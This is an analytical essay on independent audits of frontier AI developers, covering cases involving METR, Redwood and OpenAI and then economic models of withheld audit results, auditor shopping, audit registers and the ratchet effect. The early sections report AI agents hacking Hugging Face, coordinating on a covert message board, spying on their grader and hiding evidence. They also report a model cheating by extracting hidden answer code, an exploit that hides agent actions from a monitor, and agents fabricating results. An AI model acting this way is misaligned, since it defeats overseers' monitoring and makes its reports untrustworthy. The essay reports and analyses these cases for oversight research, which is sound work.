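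A review can even be designed so that its results stay private. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) sets out a range of options for what a developer might disclose after a review. In the "minimalist" option, the developer publicly acknowledges that the review took place and does nothing more, so it could cite the review to customers whether it had passed or failed. In the most comprehensive option, it publishes a summary and gives detailed results privately to key stakeholders.

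Some reports have since become more open about the conditions of testing. METR's (2026) June summary of its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began with a note on METR's independence, disclosing that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. The summary also listed METR's access, which included the final model, the model's raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. This covers much of what Staufer and colleagues found missing, and goes some way towards the two-stage testing that Bowen and colleagues wanted. SecureBio also disclosed that it had only four days to test Astra. Both disclosures came from the auditors, so they are weak evidence that developers' own system cards have improved, and two examples cannot show that such openness is now typical.

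### OpenAI's control over METR's reports

A developer with the right to approve an auditor's report may still allow unfavourable findings in it. In its June summary, METR wrote that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate of its abilities depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. OpenAI approved the summary with these findings included, though readers cannot tell whether METR softened other passages.

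OpenAI agreed to different terms for the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. It ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for the report OpenAI issued the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack on a covert message board, shared tricks for spying on the system that graded them and worked out how to hide the evidence. The publication of METR's report shows that developers cannot always suppress embarrassing findings.

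OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. But METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of the work in broad outline, and the two tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction (METR, 2026). At the top of the report, in a statement reposted by beSpacific (2026), METR said OpenAI had not removed anything important that the text did not mention. OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and METR edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Such edits could correct a misunderstanding or soften a finding, and an outsider would need the earlier draft to know which.

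The larger restrictions were on what the investigators could examine. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* carries an account by the New York Times, which has sued OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the week of the attack, though the agents had been active for about two months, and let the investigators read the logs only in its offices. It first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice to settle unanswered questions, for six days in total. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that the investigators' view of the incident "changed in big ways" over that time, and that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If the work had ended after the first visit, METR would have published a less accurate report without anyone withholding anything.

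Shlegeris, whose organisation took part, said the inquiry had covered only a small part of what happened. He thought the agents' breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important than the week METR studied. OpenAI's report covered the whole two months, but in less depth. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication, and that the collaboration set an important precedent. OpenAI also had less to gain from silence than usual, because it had already made the worst fact public in July, when it announced that its systems had hacked Hugging Face.

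METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for a third piece of work at OpenAI that summer. Between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. In a 61-page report to OpenAI, they described an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to escape security limits and act with their users' full permissions. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the public got a broad summary on 22 October, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

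This is probably the best-documented case of an auditor's detailed findings staying private, since OpenAI, METR and Redwood all acknowledge the arrangement. It may also be fairly innocent, because METR and Redwood had agreed to it and a full account of how to evade a monitoring system would help an attacker. But the same terms would also have covered a redaction that OpenAI wanted only to avoid embarrassment.

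The auditor and the developer were the same in all three cases, and the rival auditors available hardly changed between June and August, so competition cannot explain why the terms differed so much. The subject matter is a more likely reason, because a known incident and an unknown vulnerability require different degrees of secrecy.

METR has continued to publish unfavourable material. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading developers' agents defied their users, escaped from a test or fabricated results. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC whether an auditor that issued an unfavourable report would stop getting work. Anthropic and OpenAI both still signed new agreements with METR in the autumn, although OpenAI gave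 it a narrower assignment than it had proposed. But METR is well known and takes no fees, so a small firm that depends on audit income could not safely assume that developers would treat it the same way.

### What employees tell outsiders

Auditors depend on employees to point them to problems. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship among the practical obstacles to compliance reviews, but they also cite research suggesting that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior managers. They present both as possibilities, based on other industries and not on measurements at AI developers. Whether employees speak openly presumably depends on whether they expect managers to find out what they said.

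*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, collects conflicting accounts from current and former employees about unfavourable research that stays inside the company. Calvin French-Owen wrote after leaving OpenAI that most of its safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its work relevant to existential risk, whereas Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback against publishing such work. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. If that is accurate, the approval process made reassuring papers easier to publish.

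The post also cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown wary of papers that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer policy, with publication limited by the effort it takes. The post's author is confident that developers keep some safety research internal but much less sure why, and thinks that benign reasons such as lack of time probably explain most of it. These accounts concern developers' own research rather than outside audits.

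The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. These dismissals bear more directly on auditing. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. In a post printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or when. He added that "talking to METR was my job". In Balesni's written account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

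OpenAI rejects this explanation. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. They wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

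The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In September OpenAI began looking for the source of a press story about Astra's design. Balesni said its investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood and had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, denies leaking anything. Security staff examined the researchers' personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals. Wang's case seems different, since she said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access.

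OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fired the researchers for leaking or for being candid. Its remark about Signal suggests that contact with an outside researcher played some part. The remaining employees do not know which conversations got their colleagues fired. Korbak wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on" (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). Korbak and Wang both have a stake in the dispute, and nobody has surveyed the remaining employees.

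One of Balesni and Korbak's fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The approved list and notice requirement in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo give employees a clearer rule, which protects them from breaking one by accident. But managers will also know who spoke to the auditor, which is likely to discourage employees from sharing unfavourable information.

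### Why these cases give no rate

All these cases became public because somebody published a report, gave an interview or lost a job. Successfully withheld findings are missing, and researchers do not know the total number of audits, so they cannot calculate what share of unfavourable results stays hidden. Comparing developers by their number of known cases would also be misleading. A developer that admitted no auditors would have no known cases, while OpenAI appears in most of the cases here partly because it gave outsiders access and allowed them to describe their terms.

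The cases also do not isolate the effect of competition among auditors. To do that, researchers would need to compare similar audits before and after a new auditor entered the market, or between developers with many auditors to choose from and those with few. They would also need an independent measure of what each auditor should have found. So far, there have been too few audits of frontier models, and they differ too much from one another, for either comparison.

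## Theory of disclosure and of the number of auditors

Economists who study withheld results ask what outsiders should conclude when a company publishes nothing. If outsiders always assumed the worst, a developer would gain nothing by hiding a bad result, however many auditors it could hire. Economists disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what outsiders know and how carefully outsiders reason.

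### Silence as bad news

Suppose that every developer has had an audit and that everyone knows it. Each audit produces a safety score between 0 and 1, and all scores are equally likely. A developer can publish or withhold its score, but cannot forge it. Customers prefer safer models, and we assume for simplicity that they pay a price equal to the score they expect.

If every developer stayed silent, customers would expect the average score, 0.5, so every developer with a score above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Customers would then expect only 0.25 from a developer that stayed silent, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. The average of the silent group would fall to 0.125, then to about 0.06, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 had no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. Unravelling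 happens without a disclosure law, because each developer publishes to avoid being mistaken for a worse one.

The argument requires that publishing costs nothing. If publishing costs a developer 0.1, perhaps because the report gives away trade secrets, a developer with a score of 0.2 gets 0.1 from publishing and the same from staying silent, since the average score below 0.2 is 0.1. Developers below 0.2 therefore stay silent, and even customers who reason perfectly cannot tell the worst of them from the rest.

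### When nobody knows whether an audit took place

Unravelling also fails if a silent developer may have had no audit, because a developer with a poor score can then hide among those that have no score to publish. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985, as DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) recount in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*.

The example above shows how many would hide. Let each developer have an audit with probability *p*, whatever its quality, and suppose outsiders cannot tell which developers had one. Audited developers withhold scores below some cut-off, *c*. The silent group then consists of two kinds of developer:

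- A share 1 − *p* of all developers had no audit. Their average quality is 0.5.
- A share *p* × *c* had an audit and scored below the cut-off. Their average quality is *c*/2.

Customers value a silent developer at the average for the whole group, which is

[0.5(1 − *p*) + *pc*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pc*].

A developer that scores exactly *c* does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal *c*. Rearranging gives *pc*² + 2(1 − *p*)*c* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the solution is

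*c* = √(1 − *p*) / [1 + √(1 − *p*)].

If half of developers have audits (*p* = 0.5), those developers withhold every score below about 0.41. If nine in ten have them, the cut-off falls to about 0.24. It reaches zero, which restores full unravelling, only when an audit is certain.

As the share of developers with audits, *p*, increases, the share of all developers who are hiding a score rises and then falls. It is about 21% at *p* = 0.5, peaks at 25% at *p* = 0.75, and is about 22% at *p* = 0.9. The hidden scores get worse on average as *p* rises. The proportion of silent developers who are hiding a score also increases, from 29% at *p* = 0.5 to 68% at *p* = 0.9.

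Customers in this example value silent developers correctly on average, so the loss from concealment falls on the developers that had no audit. At *p* = 0.5 these developers are worth 0.5 on average, but customers value them at 0.41, and the difference goes to the developers that are hiding poor scores. *How to Sell Hard Information (2020)*, which studies how a testing firm should set its fees, points out that a company cannot avoid the suspicion of hiding a poor score by declining the test, because it cannot prove that it declined.

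Some rating businesses have let companies conceal that they had asked for a rating. When Standard & Poor's rated how well companies were governed, for example, it let each company decide whether to publish its rating and promised not to reveal which companies had asked for one. *The Ownership of Ratings* (Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada, 2007) reports that, according to the agency, a majority kept their ratings private.

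If a large AI developer has published METR's findings on several models and publishes nothing about the next, outsiders will probably notice. They would have no similar reason to suspect that it had withheld results from a short test by an unnamed auditor under a confidential contract. The theory therefore predicts more withholding of results from minor and specialised tests than from well-known audits. This prediction is hard to check because outsiders know least about the minor tests.

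### Choosing the best of several reports

So far each developer has had at most one audit. With several auditors available, a developer can also choose among their reports, and the effect of adding auditors depends on who controls publication.

Suppose a model is unsafe and each auditor independently flags it with probability 0.8 and misses the danger with probability 0.2. If the developer may publish any one report and discard the rest, it can hide the danger whenever at least one of the *n* auditors misses it, which has probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. If the developer must publish every report, the danger stays hidden only if all *n* auditors miss it, which has probability 0.2ⁿ.

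These figures are illustrations, not estimates of how accurate AI auditors are. The last two columns assume that half the time the auditors all use the same method and reach the same verdict, and the rest of the time they judge independently.

| Auditors hired | Clean report available, independent errors | All miss the danger, independent errors | Clean report available, partly shared errors | All miss the danger, partly shared errors |
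|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.008 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.0003 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

If auditors' errors are independent and a developer may choose which reports to publish, going from one auditor to five more than triples the chance that it can find a clean report. If it must publish every report, having five auditors makes a miss very unlikely. Shared errors weaken both effects. A developer has less to choose from when auditors agree, but five auditors who use the same flawed method protect the public little more than one does. If they always agreed, every figure in the table would be 0.20. AI auditors are likely to share some errors because they have similar training, use the same published tests and often see the model for the same few days. A model that behaved better when it detected a test could cause all of them to miss the same problem.

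Fees also limit how many audits a developer buys. Each further audit of the unsafe model has a 0.2 chance of a clean report, so it pays for itself only if a clean report is worth more than five times the fee. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the simplest full audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so a clean report would have to be worth more than $1.5 million to $3 million. A large developer would probably value it at more than that, so the weeks an audit takes before a release may limit the developer more than the fee does.

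If the developer must publish everything, fees instead reduce safety, because they discourage it from hiring the auditors who would have caught the danger. Even without a fee, a developer that already has a clean report risks losing the benefit of that report if it commissions another. Having five auditors in the market reduces the chance of a miss to 0.0003 only if somebody makes the developer hire all five for the same question. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 gave each of four auditors a separate subject, so each subject had only one auditor and the first row of the table applies.

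The harm from auditor shopping also depends on whether the reader knows about it. Suppose half of all models are unsafe and auditors never flag a safe one. If the developer hired only one auditor, a clean report leaves a 17% chance that the model is unsafe. If the developer could have picked that report from five, the chance is 40%. A reader who knows about the other four can adjust for them and trust the report less, while a reader who doesn't will still believe the chance is 17%.

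### Honest raters, biased ratings

The best-known model of this kind deals with credit ratings. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) wanted to explain how ratings of complicated financial products could have been too favourable before the financial crisis even if every agency had given its honest opinion. The sellers of these products, called issuers, had paid for their own ratings since the early 1970s, but inflated ratings became a widespread worry only decades later, so an explanation based on who pays has to account for the delay.

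In the model, an issuer knows the true value of an asset it wants to sell, but investors do not. The issuer can ask one or two agencies for a private rating. Each rating equals the true value plus random error, so neither agency is biased. The issuer sees the ratings, decides which to publish and then auctions the asset. Investors pay more when they expect a higher return, and less when they are uncertain about it.

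Publishing the lower of two ratings reduces investors' estimate of the asset's value but makes them more confident in that estimate. The issuer publishes both ratings when the gain in confidence outweighs the lower estimate and the cost of publication. It withholds the lower rating when that rating is far enough below the higher one. Investors then see a rating that is honest but too high on average, because the issuer selected it.

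The size of the bias depends on the asset's complexity, which Skreta and Veldkamp define as the amount of error in its ratings. Two agencies give a simple asset nearly the same rating, so the issuer gains almost nothing by choosing between them. As complexity rises, the ratings spread apart. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the higher of two ratings will be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of five about 12. At very high complexity, investors pay little attention to any rating and issuers stop buying them, so the bias disappears.

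An issuer that must publish every rating prefers a simple asset, since investors pay less for one that is hard to judge. An issuer that can choose which ratings to publish may instead make its asset more complex, because having a wider range of ratings to choose from can be worth more to it than the lost investor confidence. An AI developer could similarly prefer a vague safety claim to a precise one. Auditors will rarely disagree about how many hacking problems a model solved, but they could easily disagree about whether the model would work against its developer, so a developer has more to gain by choosing its auditor for the second question.

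Skreta and Veldkamp prove that if an issuer publishes only its best rating, adding agencies either leaves the bias unchanged or makes it worse. The bias stays the same if the issuer does not use the new agencies. Competition may also lower the price of a private rating, which would encourage issuers to collect more of them. Since every agency in the model is honest, rules that make auditors more independent would not remove this bias.

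Making investors pay for ratings would remove much of the bias, because an investor who pays for information has no reason to ignore the unfavourable part when deciding what to bid. But a rating costs an agency as much to produce for one investor as for a thousand, and investors can learn something for free by watching what better-informed investors pay. If few others are buying, each buyer has to bear a large share of the fixed cost, and the market can settle where nobody buys ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp warn that investors could then be worse off than with biased ratings. They see less danger where the buyers are large institutions that would find the information worth its full cost.

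Insurers, governments and large corporate customers could be such buyers for AI audits. Their auditors would still need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased AI system, a difficulty that the theoretical model leaves out. A large customer could require that permission in its contract, but a small one could not.

### What readers know

Skreta and Veldkamp's result depends on the assumption that investors take published ratings at face value, without allowing for ratings they have not seen. They defend this assumption by pointing to how quickly the market changed. Issuers sold under $10 billion of one type of complex product in 2000 and nearly $200 billion in 2006, so investors' experience came mostly from simpler assets, whose ratings had been reliable. Skreta and Veldkamp expect that fully sophisticated investors would treat any missing rating as bad news, which would force issuers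 to disclose every rating. The result would then reverse, because an additional agency would give investors more information and issuers could not choose which ratings to publish.

But sophistication may not be enough, because by Dye's argument readers also need to know how many ratings the issuer obtained. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues make this condition explicit in a model with honest agencies and fully rational investors. If investors can see that a company has hired an agency, every rating becomes public, through the same unravelling as before. Companies can hide ratings only if the hiring is secret. They must also have been unsure of their own quality when they bought the rating, because a company that already knew it was bad would not have paid for one.

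Competition reduces disclosure in their model too, for a different reason. A single agency, facing companies spread evenly from worst to best, sells ratings to all of them. It even accepts companies whose fees don't cover the cost of rating them, because being unrated looks worse when nearly every company has a rating, and the other companies will pay more to avoid that. Since no company can then claim to be unrated, they all disclose their ratings. Two competing agencies have to charge what a rating costs, so they can't afford to subsidise weak companies. Those companies go unrated, and others with disappointing ratings can withhold them and pass as unrated too.

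In this model, the monopoly agency charges each company the whole benefit of its rating, so no company gains by improving, a serious drawback that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues acknowledge. The mechanism also seems a poor fit for AI, because METR refuses fees and no auditor can charge every developer the full value of its report or subsidise audits of weak developers to embarrass the rest. The paper's finding about secret hiring applies to AI more easily because it does not depend on the number of agencies.

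*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999), by contrast, finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. In its model, companies know their own quality and the certifier chooses in advance how much to reveal. A monopolist does best by revealing only whether a company meets a minimal standard.

A monopolist certifier can earn more by revealing only which companies have hired it than by revealing their exact scores. Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the certifier reveals only who hired it, and every company is expected to do so, buyers assume a company without a certificate is the worst and value it at 0, but value a company with one at the average, 0.5. Every company will therefore pay up to 0.5 for a certificate that contains no information about its quality. If the certifier revealed exact scores, a company with a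 score of 0.2 would pay no more than 0.2. A rival could undermine this arrangement by offering good companies a more informative certificate at a lower fee.

The two models differ mainly on whether a certifier can keep its promise to reveal little. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues argue that it can't. A company with a score of 0.9 would gain 0.4 if the certifier published its exact score, so the company and the certifier would agree on an extra fee for publishing it. AI developers that receive good results also seem likely to want the details published, which supports this argument. *Opacity and Honest Certification (2013)* adds that quality is fixed in Lizzeri's model of a monopolist. Where quality depends on a producer's effort, as the safety of an AI model partly does, a certifier has to reveal something to give the producer a reason to make that effort.

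Still, Lizzeri's empty certificate has a close equivalent in AI. In the "minimalist" option that Homewood and colleagues describe, a developer announces that a compliance review took place and discloses nothing else. If customers came to expect this announcement from every developer, developers could need to make it to compete, even though customers would learn nothing about safety from it. A rival auditor that offered fuller reports might then help, if customers valued the extra detail.

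In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) assume that some investors understand rating agencies' conflicts of interest and discount ratings accordingly, while others trust ratings completely. The trusting investors might include pension fund managers whose pay depends little on how their investments perform. An agency has imperfect evidence of an investment's quality and proposes a rating to the issuer, which pays only if it chooses to publish the rating. In this model, agencies may also be lenient, but they risk their reputation if a product they rated highly defaults.

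Two agencies could give investors more information than one, since each has its own evidence. But a second agency also gives an issuer another chance at a good rating, which it can show to trusting investors without mentioning the bad one. If each agency is right 80% of the time and reports honestly, a bad investment gets at least one good rating with probability 0.36 when there are two agencies, compared with 0.20 when there is one. Bolton and colleagues find that this harm outweighs the benefit of the extra evidence for a wide range of conditions. Their 2009 version limits the comparison to agencies that follow the same rating policy under monopoly and competition, so the loss there comes from issuers shopping for ratings and not from any change in leniency. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, find that competition also makes agencies more likely to be lenient.

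The same three economists had earlier found that competition makes banks more honest when they recommend their own products to customers. They attribute the different result for rating agencies partly to issuers' ability to buy ratings from both agencies, which means the agencies are not always rivals, and partly to trusting investors, who tempt a monopolist and a competitor equally.

The readers of AI audits are probably also mixed. A specialist at an insurer or a government institute can ask which other audits a developer commissioned. Most people who read in a system card that outside experts tested the model cannot ask this, and few of them have experience of such claims turning out wrong. The pessimistic models are therefore more plausible as descriptions of the general public than of regulators and large customers. A developer may also shop for a favourable audit to impress the public,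 even when it knows that experts will not be misled.

### Why sellers choose easy pass/fail tests

The developer often has a say in what kind of test is run as well as who runs it. DeMarzo and colleagues study a seller that at first knows no more than anyone else about its product's quality. The seller secretly chooses a test, which may not produce a usable result, and then decides whether to disclose any result it gets. Buyers are rational, but they learn which test the seller chose only if it discloses the result.

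Under what DeMarzo and colleagues call the minimum principle, the seller chooses the test after which buyers would value silence least if they knew which test it had taken. Buyers don't see the seller's choice, so they value silence according to the test they expect. Suppose they expect test A and value silence at 0.41, while silence after the more revealing test B would deserve only 0.30. A seller that secretly switches to B has a better chance of an impressive result, and if the result is poor, it still gets 0.41 by staying silent. Buyers therefore come to expect B.

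Part of this is good news, because sellers in this model prefer tests that are more accurate and more likely to yield a result, whereas sellers in Skreta and Veldkamp's model may prefer noise. The difference is again that buyers in the first model allow for what the seller may be hiding.

To distinguish itself from sellers that stay silent, a seller needs to prove only that it is above the cut-off. Proving how far above does not change how buyers value silence, so on average the seller gains nothing from the extra detail. Unfortunately, this means sellers will choose a simple pass/fail test if it is cheaper or more reliable than a detailed one.

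Sellers will also set the pass mark too low. In the example with *p* = 0.5, the mark would be 0.41, the same as the cut-off for withholding a detailed score. Buyers learn from a pass only that the product is worth between 0.41 and 1, so they value it at the average, 0.71. A product that only just passes is overvalued by 0.30, though it is almost identical to the average product with no disclosed result. Buyers' valuations would be more accurate if such products failed. A pass mark of about 0.62 would minimise the average squared error. DeMarzo and colleagues show more generally that a regulator could improve the information in the market by raising the standard above the one sellers choose.

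DeMarzo and colleagues found that a monopolist certifier that designs the test and charges for it sets a higher standard than sellers would set for themselves, but its fees discourage some sellers from taking the test. Competition between certifiers therefore leads to more testing and lower standards. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found instead that a monopolist would test more companies than competing certifiers would, so there is no general theoretical answer to whether a single auditor would examine more developers.

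*Coarse Grades* gives another reason for simple results. A certifier that depends on companies to volunteer may have to offer a plain pass, because companies that expect a mediocre grade would otherwise stay away. Detailed grades are more common where the reviewer needs no cooperation. For example, a camera maker can't stop a website from buying its camera and scoring it. Auditors that only send prompts to a public model are in a similar position. Auditors that need internal records depend on developers to volunteer, so the audits with the deepest access may produce the least detailed public verdicts unless a law or a strong contract requires more detail.

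### A register of audits

In many of these models, the remedy is to let outsiders know which audits took place. Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay for a rating before they see it and that every rating they request automatically becomes public. Payment in advance removes the agency's incentive to flatter the client but does not stop the client from discarding an honest rating it dislikes. OpenAI already pays auditors regardless of the result but lacks automatic disclosure. Bolton and colleagues also suggest that someone oversee the agencies' methods, since an agency that is sure of its fee has less reason to do careful work.

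*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a national register of AI audit results. Auditors would include every result in their reports. Either the public or approved applicants could read summaries on the register, and regulators would have fuller access. One of the paper's examples is HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. HireVue controlled the scope of an audit by the consulting company ORCAA, managed the publicity and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results.

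A register of results leaves out audits that never produced a report. The theory suggests that the developer and auditor should also register an audit when they sign the contract, before either knows the result. The entry could give the auditor, the model version, the subject and the expected completion date, without any confidential findings. When the audit ended, the auditor would add a summary or record that the developer had terminated the work. An entry with no result after the expected date would then count against the developer, much as silence does in the first example. Readers could also detect selective reporting, for example if a system card described only four of six registered audits.

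The European Code of Practice does a small part of this, since developers that sign it send available outside reports to the AI Office. But the office cannot tell from those reports alone which audits ended without a report.

To get round a register, a developer could informally ask an auditor what it would probably conclude, and sign a contract only if it liked the answer. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that it is hard to separate a formal rating from informal advice, and that rules against discussing a possible rating could infringe free speech. A developer could also choose an auditor with a history of lenient reports, without discarding any result. Bolton and colleagues note that mandatory disclosure would not stop this implicit kind of shopping.

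Developers could also avoid disclosing a bad result by making a small change to the model. Skreta and Veldkamp write that issuers often restructured an asset after a disappointing private rating, so the rating no longer applied to anything on sale. AI developers change their models constantly and may test many versions before a release, as Meta did with 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena. A register would need rules for deciding when a changed model counts as a new one, because otherwise a developer could honestly report that the model with the bad result no longer exists.

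A register also would not reveal what the developer withheld from the auditor, or correct an auditor's leniency. It might make concealment more attractive, as any duty to publish can. Disclosure also has legitimate drawbacks, and Raji and colleagues suggest limiting it in some cases. For instance, the American body that inspects company auditors keeps certain criticisms private if the audit firm fixes the problem within 12 months. A similar delay would suit a finding that could help an attacker, provided the register showed that an undisclosed finding existed.

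The most serious difficulty is that a register might reduce the number of audits. In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, a seller has a reason to pay for a test only because buyers can't see whether it took one. If they could, a seller that knew no more than buyers did would expect the same average valuation with or without the test, so it would skip the test and save the fee. A developer would still want an audit if it was confident in its AI model or needed the findings to make the model safer. But a developer that was unsure what an auditor would find, and wanted the audit mainly as a credential, would do better not to hire one. A register would therefore work best alongside a legal duty to be audited, which most developers do not yet have.

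## Theory of the ratchet effect and of switching costs

Models of disclosure start after an auditor has made its finding. The ratchet effect occurs earlier, when a developer hides a weakness from its auditor because revealing it would lead to harder terms at the next audit. Researchers first noticed the effect in factories.

### Why able workers hold back

Around 1930 the industrial sociologist Stanley Mathewson collected accounts from workers who were paid by output. When workers in one department of a large tyre plant raised their earnings to $12 a day, the company immediately cut the piece rate. One employee told Mathewson that they could do much more but were now careful to earn no more than $7. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) uses this case to introduce the problem.

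Soviet planners raised the target of any factory that met or exceeded it, as Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, so managers had less reason to produce as much as they could. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a manager who knows how the planner will adjust the target and weighs a larger bonus now against harder targets later.

Weitzman's planner follows a fixed rule. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, considered this unrealistic, because planners rarely bind themselves in advance. In their model a factory is either productive or unproductive, and only the factory knows which. The planner offers a bonus scheme, sees how much the factory produces, and offers a new scheme for a second period. A productive factory can hide its productivity by producing as little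 as an unproductive one. It gives up some profit in the first period but gets easier terms in the second. It does this if the later gain, discounted for the delay, exceeds the profit it gives up.

The gain from hiding depends on what other factories do. If most productive factories reveal themselves, the planner takes low output as good evidence of low productivity and sets generous terms, which makes hiding attractive. If they all hide, the planner learns nothing from low output and sets less generous terms. For intermediate costs of hiding, some productive factories therefore hide and others don't. The planner can discourage hiding by offering a higher first-period bonus than it would if the two sides dealt only once.

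The ratchet effect requires private information, repeated dealings, and no binding contract for the later period. A planner that could commit would never do worse and would often do better. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners don't commit. A successor may not honour the promise, long plans are expensive to write, and a planner may expect to learn things it cannot yet describe. All three apply to AI audits. OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo are short, and nobody can specify what a finding should mean for a model that does not yet exist.

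### Why small concealments are hard to prevent

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies a regulator that pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees the project's cost, but not how hard the firm worked or how efficient it is, and efficiency can take any value within a range. If the regulator could commit in advance to a second-period scheme, it would offer the same scheme in both periods and the ratchet effect would disappear. Without commitment, no first-period scheme can induce every firm to reveal exactly how efficient it is.

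The reason is that the firm loses very little by exaggerating slightly. Suppose that cutting costs by an amount *e* takes effort that the firm values at *e*²/2. In the first period the firm receives a fixed price and keeps whatever it saves, so its best choice is *e* = 1. If it cuts costs by only 0.9, it loses 0.1 in money but saves 0.095 in effort, so it is worse off by only 0.005. The regulator then believes that the firm is less efficient than it is, and sets a second-period target that is 0.1 too easy. This is worth 0.095 to the firm, or 19 times what it gave up. If the firm exaggerates by only 0.05, it gains 39 times what it gives up.

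A developer may face similar incentives. Hiding an entire training run from an auditor would take a lot of work and could be ruinous if discovered, whereas slightly understating a known weakness takes almost no effort and carries little risk. The theory therefore suggests that developers will distort the truth slightly more often than they hide something large. This would not hold if auditors severely punished even small omissions.

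The result also depends on how harshly the regulator uses what it learns. In the model, a firm that has fully revealed its efficiency makes no profit in the second period. Laffont and Tirole cite work by David Baron and David Besanko in which the regulator must treat the firm fairly in the second period, and firms can fully reveal their efficiency.

### What a rival employer changes

In most ratchet models, an agent that dislikes its new terms can only quit, and quitting is worth the same to every agent. Charness and colleagues think these assumptions fit a labour market only where changing jobs is very difficult. Where changing jobs is easier, an able worker can take the same skills to another employer.

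*The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Secondhand Workers* (Kanemoto and MacLeod, 1992) shows that competition for experienced workers can make piece rates efficient again, because able workers no longer need to hide their ability. According to the 1987 version, *The Ratchet Effect, the Market for Senior Workers, and Intertemporal Commitment*, this holds even if rival employers learn none of what the first employer discovered.

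The values in Charness and colleagues' model help to explain why. The firm lets workers keep everything they produce but charges a fee for using its equipment. After the cost of effort, but before the fee, the job is worth 25 to a less able worker and 50 to an able one. A firm that can't tell them apart charges 25, which leaves the able worker with 25. If the able worker reveals that ability in the first period, the firm charges 50 in the second and the worker keeps nothing, for a total of 25 over both periods. The able worker does better by producing only as much as a less able colleague, which leaves 12.5 in the first period and 25 in the second, for a total of 37.5.

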